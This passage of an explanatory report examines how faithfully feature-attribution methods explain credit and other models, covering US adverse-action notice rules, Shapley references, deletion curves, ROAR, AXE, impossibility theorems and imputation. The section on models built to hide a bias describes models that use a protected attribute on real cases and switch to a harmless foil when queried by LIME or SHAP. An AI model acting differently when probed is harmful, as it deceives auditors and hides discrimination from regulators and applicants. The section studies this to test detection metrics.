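The commentary also specifies which process the notice must describe. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns them down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the lender bought a credit score from another company, listing the factors that lowered that score is not enough, because those factors explain the other company's calculation. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

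The CFPB is less definite about how to choose the reasons. Its two example methods both find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

These two methods can give different reasons. Both require each factor to have its own score, so this example treats the two bureaus' reports as a single factor, "missed payment", worth 0.6. Suppose 80% of the lender's applicants have a missed payment and 10% have high card balances.

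| Factor | Denied applicant | Applicants who just passed | Gap | All applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| High card balances | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Applicants who only just pass have high card balances and no missed payments, so comparing this person with them makes the missed payment the only reason. Comparing this person with all applicants puts high card balances first, since missed payments are so common. The CFPB explicitly allows both methods, but only the missed payment explains why this person failed where others passed.

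### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB used to have more specific guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A footnote added that methods for explaining a model after the fact produce approximations, and that lenders must be able to check that these are accurate, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covered how lenders that use artificial intelligence may use the regulator's sample forms.

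The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The agency gave three reasons: it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back on enforcement, and it did not think that anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The withdrawal took effect on 12 May 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

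The agency then changed Regulation B itself in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its official page on the regulation, describes the changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists the same three subjects and gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

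The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

The 2022 circular cited court decisions and a Senate report from 1976 for the purposes of the notices. Lenders who know that they must explain a denial should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records. These purposes still apply without the circular, and they affect which test of faithfulness suits a notice. A lender could hide a forbidden reason behind an innocent one unless it had to reveal what the model actually used, so deterring discrimination requires that disclosure.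 To help applicants, the lender must reveal which factors would affect the decision if they changed.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo propose using Shapley values to pick the reasons. They take an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the reference and list the factors that contribute most to the difference in score. They usually work with the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of default, because models of this kind tend to be simpler on that scale.

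The example uses simulated records for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features each, and a neural network that estimates the probability of default. The bank declines anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.25. The reference has the 75th percentile value of each feature and a default probability of 0.016. One declined applicant, at 0.294, is just above the threshold. The length of this applicant's credit history accounts for about 60% of the difference in log-odds from the reference, and recent credit inquiries account for 31%.

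But most of that difference has little to do with the denial. The applicant's log-odds are −0.88, the reference's are −4.12 and the threshold is −1.10. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, about 7% of the 3.24 that the attribution divides up. The rest is the difference between an applicant who barely qualifies and an excellent one. Inquiries contribute about 1.0, so fewer inquiries might have been enough for approval even without a longer credit history. That isn't certain, because a Shapley value averages over many mixtures of the two applicants.

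Nair and colleagues allow any approved reference and discuss the drawbacks of several. It is common to use the best or nearly best value of every feature, but they consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable. The nearest point at which the applicant would qualify would show the smallest changes needed. However, the bank only estimates where the boundary lies, and a reference that varies by applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Another option is the nearest qualifying point that differs only in features the applicant can change, such as the number of cards they apply for. This reference would leave the age of their credit history fixed, because they can't quickly increase it.

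Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the boundary between approval and denial. A notice explains why the lender denied a loan, one of the CFPB's two methods uses applicants who barely passed, and applicants who want to qualify need to know where they fell short. Such a reference seems to suit the purpose of a notice, but the rules do not require it. The CFPB's other method uses the average of all applicants, and the lender might not approve someone with that average.

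The loan model supports using a close reference, since the attribution for high balances drops from 0.4 to zero when the applicant is compared with someone who has only high balances and so just qualifies. A lender can also average over several references, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does with applicants who passed. If the person with none of the factors has weight $w$ and the person with only high balances has weight $1-w$, high balances get $0.4w$ and each missed payment still gets 0.3, so high balances come first only if $w$ is above 0.75. The definition of the Shapley value does not determine which weights the lender should use.

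### Sharing out a joint effect

Even with a fixed reference, the lender has to decide what to do with factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues worked out what test of faithfulness a notice passes when it lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. The tester picks a set $D$ of the $m$ factors, leaving out at least one, with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

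and switches those factors to the reference's values. The tester records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons were in $D$. Among notices of the same length, the one with the highest correlation between the two is exactly the one that lists the largest Shapley values.

For the three loan factors and a reference of zeros, all six possible sets are equally likely. The score falls by 0.4 on average when the set includes C and by 0.2 when it does not. For A, the averages are 0.33 and 0.27. The correlations are 0.45 for C and 0.15 for A, so a notice with one reason would list high card balances. In this test, a faithful notice lists factors that tend to go with large falls in the score across many artificial mixtures of two people. This standard is coherent, but few applicants would guess that "principal reason" means this.

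Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the standard conflicts with what an applicant needs. A short credit history and high utilisation (using a large share of the available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency raises them by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changes |
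|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value splits the joint effect of 4 equally between the two factors that cause it, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries instead. Yet correcting either of the factors behind the joint effect would remove all 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries would. If the applicant were 3.5 above the threshold, correcting the utilisation figure alone would get the loan approved, but correcting only one of the listed factors would not. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't list it.

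Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank the notices differently for this applicant. When delinquency and inquiries are the only factors left, they keep 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair, so the Shapley notice is also the best by sufficiency, meaning it best reproduces the denial. Removing that pair lowers the log-odds by 5.5, but removing delinquency and high utilisation lowers the log-odds by 7, so a notice listing the latter pair is better by comprehensiveness and more useful for overturning the denial.

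Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in cases of overdetermination, so Shanklin and colleagues reject it as a general rule for lenders. For the loan, this method would ignore both missed payments and list high card balances, which never decide the outcome. The Shapley value does give some credit to both missed payments. It divides a joint effect without counting any of it twice, which is a sensible way to assign responsibility for a score. But lenders do not report shares in a notice, and the rules do not define principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares.

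Grouping factors can also change the ranking. If the lender treated credit history and utilisation as one factor, the pair would get the full 4 and come first. Nair and colleagues recommend grouping closely correlated features because mixing their values can produce unrealistic applicants for whom the model is unreliable. When they grouped the features for an applicant with a default probability of 0.858, delinquency accounted for 76% of the difference from the reference and credit history for 30%, with small negative contributions from other groups. Before grouping, the separate delinquency features accounted for 31%, 29% and 17%, and credit history, at 27%, ranked above one of them.

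However, a group of features may be too vague for a notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large contribution from a group of card features does not show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit. The values for the separate features do not show this either, because they generally don't add up to the value for the group.

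Shanklin and colleagues do not say how a lender should rank factors that interact. They leave the choices of assessment and aggregation for later work, and they consider only denials made by a model and a threshold without human review. A lender could avoid part of the ranking problem by stating the combination, for example "short credit history together with high utilisation". The CFPB does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against an applicant, but its commentary does not forbid doing so. For the applicant in the example, this reason would be accurate about the model and would show that fixing either problem could help.

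## Testing an explanation by changing the input

The most common substitute for ground truth is to change whatever an explanation marks as important and record what happens to the output. This requires access to the model but no knowledge of the true cause. For example, a lender could check a reason such as "short credit history together with high utilisation" by correcting the utilisation figure and running the model again. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests change the input in one step, while others change it gradually or with random noise.

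### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows how the output changes as the tester removes features in order of importance. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used such curves to compare ways of explaining a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rank small patches of the scan by the importance the explanation gives them.
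2. Remove the top 5% of patches and record the model's confidence.
3. Remove the next 5%, and continue until nothing is left.
4. Plot confidence against the share removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the top-ranked patches mattered, confidence falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a large area is good.

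The two curves can disagree. For the loan applicant with a missed payment at each bureau (A and B) and high card balances (C), setting factors to zero or restoring them one at a time gives these scores:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.57 | 0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.63 |
| A, B, C | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.57 |
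| A, C, B | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 |

The ranking A, C, B is the worst by deletion and the best by insertion.

For language models, the tester can delete sentences from the prompt and measure how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 such comparisons on two datasets, and concludes that the method better captures the model's causal reasoning. The wins show only that the method is better at finding sentences whose deletion affects the likelihood of the original answer. The comparison may also be unfair, because methods spread their scores differently and a test can then remove more information for one method than for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026)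 proposes a correction for this.

### Prediction gaps

For tables of records, testers often add noise to features instead of deleting them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average size of the change in output when the tester adds random noise to the $n$ top-ranked features and leaves the rest alone:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\big|\,m(x) - m(x + \delta_{\text{top}})\,\big|$$

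Here $m$ is the model and $\delta_{\text{top}}$ is noise added only to the top-ranked features, usually drawn from a normal distribution. A high PGI is good. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same calculation for the features ranked as unimportant, so a low value is good.

The result depends on how much noise the tester adds. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and ignores $x_2$. The data form four clusters, centred where each feature is 2 or −2. For an input at (2, 2), an explanation that attributes the output to $x_2$ always has a PGI of zero. One that correctly attributes it to $x_1$ should score higher, but its PGI is the chance that the noise moves $x_1$ below zero, which is about 0.00003 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5,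 0.02 if it is 1, and 0.31 if it is 4. Only wide noise clearly separates the right explanation from the wrong one, and wide noise often produces points where there are no data. To choose a good width in advance, the tester would need to know roughly where the model's output changes, which is part of what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

### The off-distribution problem

Both kinds of test can produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model was trained on. If the output changes, the tester cannot tell whether it changed because the model lost information it needed or because the input was unusual.

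In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, which cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network of the same design on images altered in this way, it was right 63.53% of the time. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

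Poolpol and colleagues compared four ways of removing patches from the MRI scans. They painted patches in extreme black or white, beyond any brightness in the test scans, or in the darkest shade of the scan itself. They also tried attention masking, which takes a patch out of the network's calculations altogether. The areas under the deletion curves for some of the methods were:

| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest shade | White | Attention masking |
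|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the model's confidence falls so quickly that the explanations hardly beat a random ranking, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The top two methods swap ranks between columns, but this may be chance because their margins of error overlap. The model was right only 57% of the time, which limits what the study can show about better models.

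Another way to avoid the problem is to use a more realistic replacement. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines a model that predicts lung cancer risk from scans. It used a generative model to replace lung nodules with healthy-looking tissue, so the altered scan still looked like a scan. Cruder replacements gave unstable attributions. However, the generative model worked less well on unusually large nodules, and any such test depends on how well a second model fills the gap.

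### Retraining without the removed features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researchers replace the top 10% with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, training five networks each time to average out random variation between training runs. If the method found the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random.

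In tests by Hooker and colleagues on three image collections, gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did much better. ROAR became a widely used benchmark, but its flaw is that it measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

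Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested a ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing those features quickly reduced the model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed too, which they took as proof that ROAR had exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 features shared a common disturbance, and the best linear model gives weight to uninformative features to cancel it, like the suppressor $x_2$ discussed earlier. The original model therefore generally used the uninformative features and became less accurate without them. Retraining showed only that the data allowed another model to predict accurately without them.

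Duplicated information causes the opposite error. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, a retrained model can switch to the other, so removing the feature the original model used appears harmless. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark persistently gives better scores to blurry attributions, as does ROAD, a later test that tries to avoid off-distribution inputs without retraining.

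### Models trained to accept masked inputs

The tester would not have to choose between a confused model and a different one if the original model could handle missing inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained models with this in mind. Their method has three steps:

1. While training the model for its task, hide words in half of the examples behind a mask symbol. The share hidden varies at random from none to all of them. Leave the other half of the examples intact.
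2. Run a statistical test on the model's internal activity to check that masked inputs look normal to it.
3. Mask the words an explanation ranks highest, recalculate the ranking, and mask the next group. The explanation counts as faithful if performance falls below what random masking produces.

The recalculation in the third step helps with overdetermination. In the loan example, masking A alone changes nothing, but once A is masked, recalculating reveals the model's dependence on B.

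Madsen's account for general readers, *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True*, reports that the training did not reduce ordinary performance on any of 16 text classification datasets. With every word masked, the models did as well as always guessing the most common answer, which is the best possible result without seeing the words. An explanation's score is the gap between its curve and the random one, as a share of the largest possible gap. Integrated gradients often scored two to five times higher than under an earlier test that relied on retraining. The two tests used different models, and the new ones may be easier to explain, so the higher scores don't mean the explanations became two to five times more accurate.

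The same idea works for text generators. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built masking into the initial training of Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring hidden words. They call an attribution faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a change of a kind that occurred in training. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The approach is promising for new models, but it does not help explain a model that a lender already uses.

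When a test takes little compute, researchers can also use it to search for the explanation with the best score. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this by trying different orders of masking and keeping the most damaging ones. The search was among their best-performing methods, as expected, because it chose its explanations using the same test that evaluated them.

### The circularity argument

Rawal and colleagues argue that a similar problem affects the comparison of explanation methods in general. Many tests start by generating altered inputs $z$ around the original input $x$. They then measure how well the attributions $I$ predict the model's output on them:

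$$\ell = \text{average over } z \text{ of } F\big(m(z),\; m(x) + I \cdot (z - x)\big)$$

$F$ is a measure of the error, such as its square, so a low $\ell$ is good. But one way to produce attributions is to pick the numbers that minimise $\ell$, and no other method can then get a better score. With normally distributed noise and squared errors, this method is essentially LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the gradient. If the altered inputs are mixtures of the original and an average record, suitably weighted, the method is SHAP. The choice of noise therefore determines which method scores best.

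Infidelity, described earlier, is a test of this form. Shanklin and colleagues note that its inventors presented it as an objective measure, but it is objective only once someone fixes the distribution of changes. For the loan, whether the plain gradient or the Shapley values did better depended on the choice of which factors to remove. An explainer built for the version in which all seven ways of removing factors are equally likely would return 0.225 for each missed payment and 0.325 for high balances. It would beat both methods, with an infidelity of 0.032 against 0.051 for the Shapley values, even though its numbers add up to only 0.775 for a score of 1.0.

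The argument is sound for tests that compare predicted and actual changes, but Rawal and colleagues take it slightly too far when they include PGI. By their own definition, PGI uses only the list of top features and ignores the size of the attributions, so LIME is not guaranteed to get the highest score, though one could still search for the list that does. Fitting an explanation to the test is sometimes appropriate. An applicant who wants to know what would happen after particular changes to their record needs the explanation that best predicts the effects of those changes. But the result is not neutral evidence that one method is better than another for every purpose.

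Some tests are circular in a simpler way. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers sometimes score attributions by whether they add up to the difference in output, a test that integrated gradients passes automatically. Other researchers compare an explanation method with one they trust. DFKI's guide cites the objection that this comparison may only reproduce biases the methods share. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) supports that objection. It compared attributions for features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly, and found that how closely methods agreed with each other did not indicate how closely they matched the effects.

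### AXE, a test that uses only real records

Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative that never runs the model on artificial inputs. Their test, AXE, asks whether the top-ranked features are enough to predict the model's output from other records. It needs a dataset, the model's output for each record, and an explanation for each record. The tester chooses two numbers, $n$ for how many top features to use and $k$ for how many neighbours to consult. For each record:

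1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Delete all other features from the whole dataset.
3. Find the $k$ records closest to this one on the features that remain.
4. Predict the model's output for this record from its outputs for those neighbours.
5. Check the prediction against what the model actually returned.

The AXE score is the share of correct predictions. In the example with four clusters, the nearest neighbours of (2, 2) by $x_1$ all have an output of 1, so the correct explanation scores about 1.0. The nearest neighbours by $x_2$ include points from both sides of the boundary, so the wrong explanation scores about 0.5. The score hardly depends on $k$, whereas PGI depends heavily on the amount of noise.

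### Models built to hide a bias

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to deceive LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues described the design in a 2019 paper. It exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs. The models base decisions about real cases on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but switch to a harmless feature, the foil, when an input looks artificial. LIME or SHAP then reports the foil as the main reason for the decision.

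The test covered three datasets: German credit records, COMPAS (records used to predict reoffending) and statistics on crime in US communities. The credit models favoured men and the other models favoured white people. The researchers built some models to fool LIME and others to fool SHAP, using one or two other features as foils, which made ten settings. In each setting they wrote explanations that each named one feature. A metric passed if it scored the explanation naming the protected attribute better than any explanation naming a foil.

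| Metric | Failures in ten settings |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| PGI | 3 |
| PGU | 7 |

PGI and PGU together failed ten of their 20 tests. For the credit model built to fool LIME, PGI was higher for the foil (0.148) than for the protected attribute (0.032), while AXE was higher for the protected attribute (1.00) than for the foil (0.68). Some of PGI's passes were also weak. On the COMPAS model built to fool LIME with one foil, PGI passed because it was 0.006 for the protected attribute and zero for the foil, but it averaged 0.067 for features that were neither.

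The results are good evidence against relying on PGI or PGU when someone may have tampered with the model. They are weaker evidence for AXE as a general test of faithfulness, because these models used only one feature on real records. That feature predicted their decisions almost perfectly, and a test of predictiveness such as AXE should do best in that situation.

### An unused copy of a used feature

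A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose the data with four clusters had a third column, $x_3$, that always equals $x_1$ but that the model does not use. Any record would have the same nearest neighbours by $x_3$ as by $x_1$, so AXE would make the same predictions from either column and give both explanations the same score, about 1.0 for the record at (2, 2). Yet changing $x_1$ enough would reverse the output, while changing $x_3$ would never affect it. No choice of $k$ would make the two scores differ, because the columns are identical.

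AXE can also miss a feature that the model uses. In the earlier suppressor example, an explanation that names only $x_2$ would score about 0.5, the same as one that names an irrelevant feature, because $x_2$ is informative only together with $x_1$.

AXE therefore measures how well features predict the model's decisions, not whether they cause them. Rawal and colleagues explicitly define a good explanation as one that identifies the most predictive features, citing studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict a model's decisions. But an auditor cannot use AXE to find out whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex, or something closely correlated with it. Changing the applicant's sex in the record would help answer that question, provided the model was not built to detect the change.

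### What attributions cannot reveal

Even without any deception, people may draw conclusions from attributions that the numbers do not support. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs.
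- The method is linear, meaning that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input being explained, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The model could be almost any function, including one that behaves in a chosen way near the input and follows straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks are usually flexible enough.

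Someone may want to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. By the theorem, no rule based only on the attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. For any such rule, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two possible behaviours add up to at most 1, and tossing a coin achieves a total of 1.

For a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, the attribution is 1 for a model that outputs $x$. It is also 1 for a model that outputs $3x$ up to 0.5 and $2 - x$ after that, because both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Raising the input to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. The attribution gives the total difference correctly,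 but doesn't show whether the output will rise or fall if the input increases further.

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so attributions might still work on ordinary models even if no guarantee is possible. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions revealed the effects of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near random on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, and one pixel rarely matters much, so these results may be less relevant to the heat maps people usually look at.

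Several questions can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the attributions reveal its behaviour. For a very small change to the input, the gradient gives a reliable answer. For larger changes, the tester can run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the tester wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. By a formula in the paper, five random queries would detect such a feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of queries at roughly 20,000, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. They conclude that people should first state exactly what they want to know and then test that directly.

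One response has been to drop completeness, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue is too restrictive in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They keep linearity, defining attributions for very simple models and building up to complex ones by addition. The theorem no longer applies to their methods, but the methods may still be unable to answer the questions the theorem is about. In one of their examples, a feature's attribution is the model's average output at that feature's current value, which does not show whether a higher value would raise or lower the output.

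*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, so a lender that gives grouped reasons might avoid some of the difficulty.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the features can be faithful to each model and also stay the same after retraining, because equally good models can rank the features in opposite orders. They checked the theorem with Lean, a proof-checking language. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the paper is wrong to describe a different theorem, by Bilodeau and colleagues, as showing that the two properties cannot coexist.

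## Explanations when inputs or knowledge are missing

Tests that change the input need a complete record and a model that the tester can run. But an applicant's record may be incomplete, or the explanation method may have to treat a known value as unknown. Something outside the record, such as an instruction to the system, may have determined the outcome. The tester may also have little data, or see only the model's outputs. More data would help with only some of these problems.

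### A value missing from the record

Suppose the loan applicant has a missed payment at the first bureau (A) and high card balances (C), but the second bureau's report (B) never arrived. The model needs a value for B, so the lender fills one in. With an all-zero comparison, the Shapley values are:

| B filled in as | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
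| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The score is the same either way, but the leading reason changes from high balances to the missed payment at the first bureau. A lender that checked only whether the gap affected the decision would wrongly conclude that it could ignore the gap.

If the lender's software filled in a missed payment, the model computed the score from two missed payments, so 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are faithful to that calculation. They may still be wrong about the applicant, whose second report might have been clean. The explanation should therefore include the missing report, the lender's assumption, and the fact that high balances would not have come first if the lender had assumed a clean report.

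Filling in a missing value with an estimate is called imputation. Single imputation produces one completed dataset, for example by replacing every gap with the feature's average. Multiple imputation produces several, with different plausible values in the gaps. The analyst repeats the whole analysis on each copy and combines the results with Rubin's rules, which the statistician Donald Rubin devised. For $m$ copies, the combined attribution and its variance are

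$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j, \qquad T = \bar W + \Big(1+\frac{1}{m}\Big)V$$

where $\phi_j$ is the attribution from copy $j$, $\bar W$ is the average of the variances that the copies give separately, and $V$ is the variance of the attributions between copies. Single imputation leaves out the second term, because a single copy gives no indication of how much the answer depends on the filled-in values.

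Suppose the lender makes five copies of the record, filling in B as clean in three and as a missed payment in two. A's attribution is 0.6 in the first three and 0.3 in the other two, which averages 0.48. $V$ is 0.027, and $\bar W$ is zero because the formula is exact for each copy. $T$ is then 0.0324, for a standard error of 0.18. C gets 0.4 in every copy, so A's lead of 0.08 is well within one standard error. For a single applicant, it would be clearer to report both possible values for A, 0.6 and 0.3, since no possible record gives 0.48. An average makes more sense for a feature's importance across a whole dataset.

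The result also depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish between values missing purely by chance, those whose absence depends on recorded information, and those whose absence depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. If people with missed payments were more likely to have no report at the second bureau, and nothing else in their records revealed this, the filled-in reports would be too favourable however many copies the lender made.

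### What imputation does to measures of importance

Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested how well single and multiple imputation account for this uncertainty. They simulated 1,000 rows of data from a known formula, deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the values, and filled the gaps with one of four methods. Two were single imputation methods, one using the average and the other using MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the other features. The other two were versions of MICE, a multiple imputation method, with 10, 20 or 40 filled-in copies of the data depending on how much was missing.

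They then trained models on resampled versions of each completed dataset and calculated 95% confidence intervals for three measures of a feature's influence. These were the average size of its Shapley values, its permutation importance (the increase in a model's error after shuffling the feature's values), and the average prediction at each value of the feature. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often the intervals contained the reference value, which they had estimated from 10,000 runs with no missing data. A correct 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

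Single imputation generally gave intervals that were too narrow and missed the reference too often. Filling in averages did particularly badly for Shapley values and permutation importance. In the main simulations, it even made the intervals for permutation importance narrower as more data went missing, because the filled-in values were all identical. MissForest came close to the results for complete data when only 10% was missing. In most settings, only multiple imputation gave intervals that contained the reference close to 95% of the time.

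Part of that success may be luck. Golchian and Wright found that MICE overestimated the variance while their resampling method underestimated it, and they warn that these errors, which often cancelled out, may not do so elsewhere. Coverage could also get worse when a value's absence depended on the value itself.

Another experiment used data on 1,599 Portuguese red wines, with 40% of the values deleted at random. The task was to predict a quality score from chemical measurements.

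| Data | Mean squared error | Importance of alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.41 | Highest of all features |
| Gaps filled with averages | 0.48 | Greatly understated |
| Multiple imputation | 0.42 | Closer to the complete data |

Golchian and Wright consider the change in error small, although 0.48 is 17% above 0.41. The change in alcohol's importance was much larger. Averages replace the very high and very low alcohol contents that would have shown how strongly alcohol affects quality. The confidence intervals also narrowed, so the incorrect estimate appeared more certain than the correct one.

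"Understated" here means lower than in models trained on the complete data. A model trained with averages in place of missing values may rely less on alcohol, and a low importance would then be faithful to that model. The study therefore measures how well an analyst can recover the explanation that complete data would have given. That is the right test for learning about wine, but a lender has to explain the model it used, even if that model was trained on poorly filled data.

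Good predictions do not guarantee accurate attributions. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared imputation methods on California housing data. With 40% of values missing, filling gaps with averages gave a lower prediction error than MICE (0.250 against 0.271) but a higher error in the Shapley values (0.129 against 0.082). The study also reports large errors for XGBoost, which can handle gaps without imputation. But the reference was a linear model trained on complete data, and XGBoost's Shapley values could have differed from that model's even with nothing missing.

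Vo and colleagues also show that filling in a missing value with the average can hide that feature in an individual explanation. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, so a feature filled in with the average always gets a Shapley value of zero. An applicant whose missing income was filled in this way would never see income among the reasons, even if the lender would have approved the loan had it known the true figure.

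Sometimes a feature is missing from every record at a site, for example because a hospital never runs a particular test. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) reports that imputing the missing values biased the Shapley values, with squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods without imputation. Its method estimates attributions at a site with complete records and uses the incomplete sites only to reduce random error, after screening out sites whose data look incompatible.

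### What "absent" means inside the explainer

Even when a record is complete, the explainer has to replace the values of the features it treats as absent. Marginal replacement draws the new values from the whole dataset, ignoring the features that are present. Conditional replacement draws only values that are plausible given those features. These rules produce the two versions of the Shapley value discussed earlier, the first true to the model and the second true to the data.

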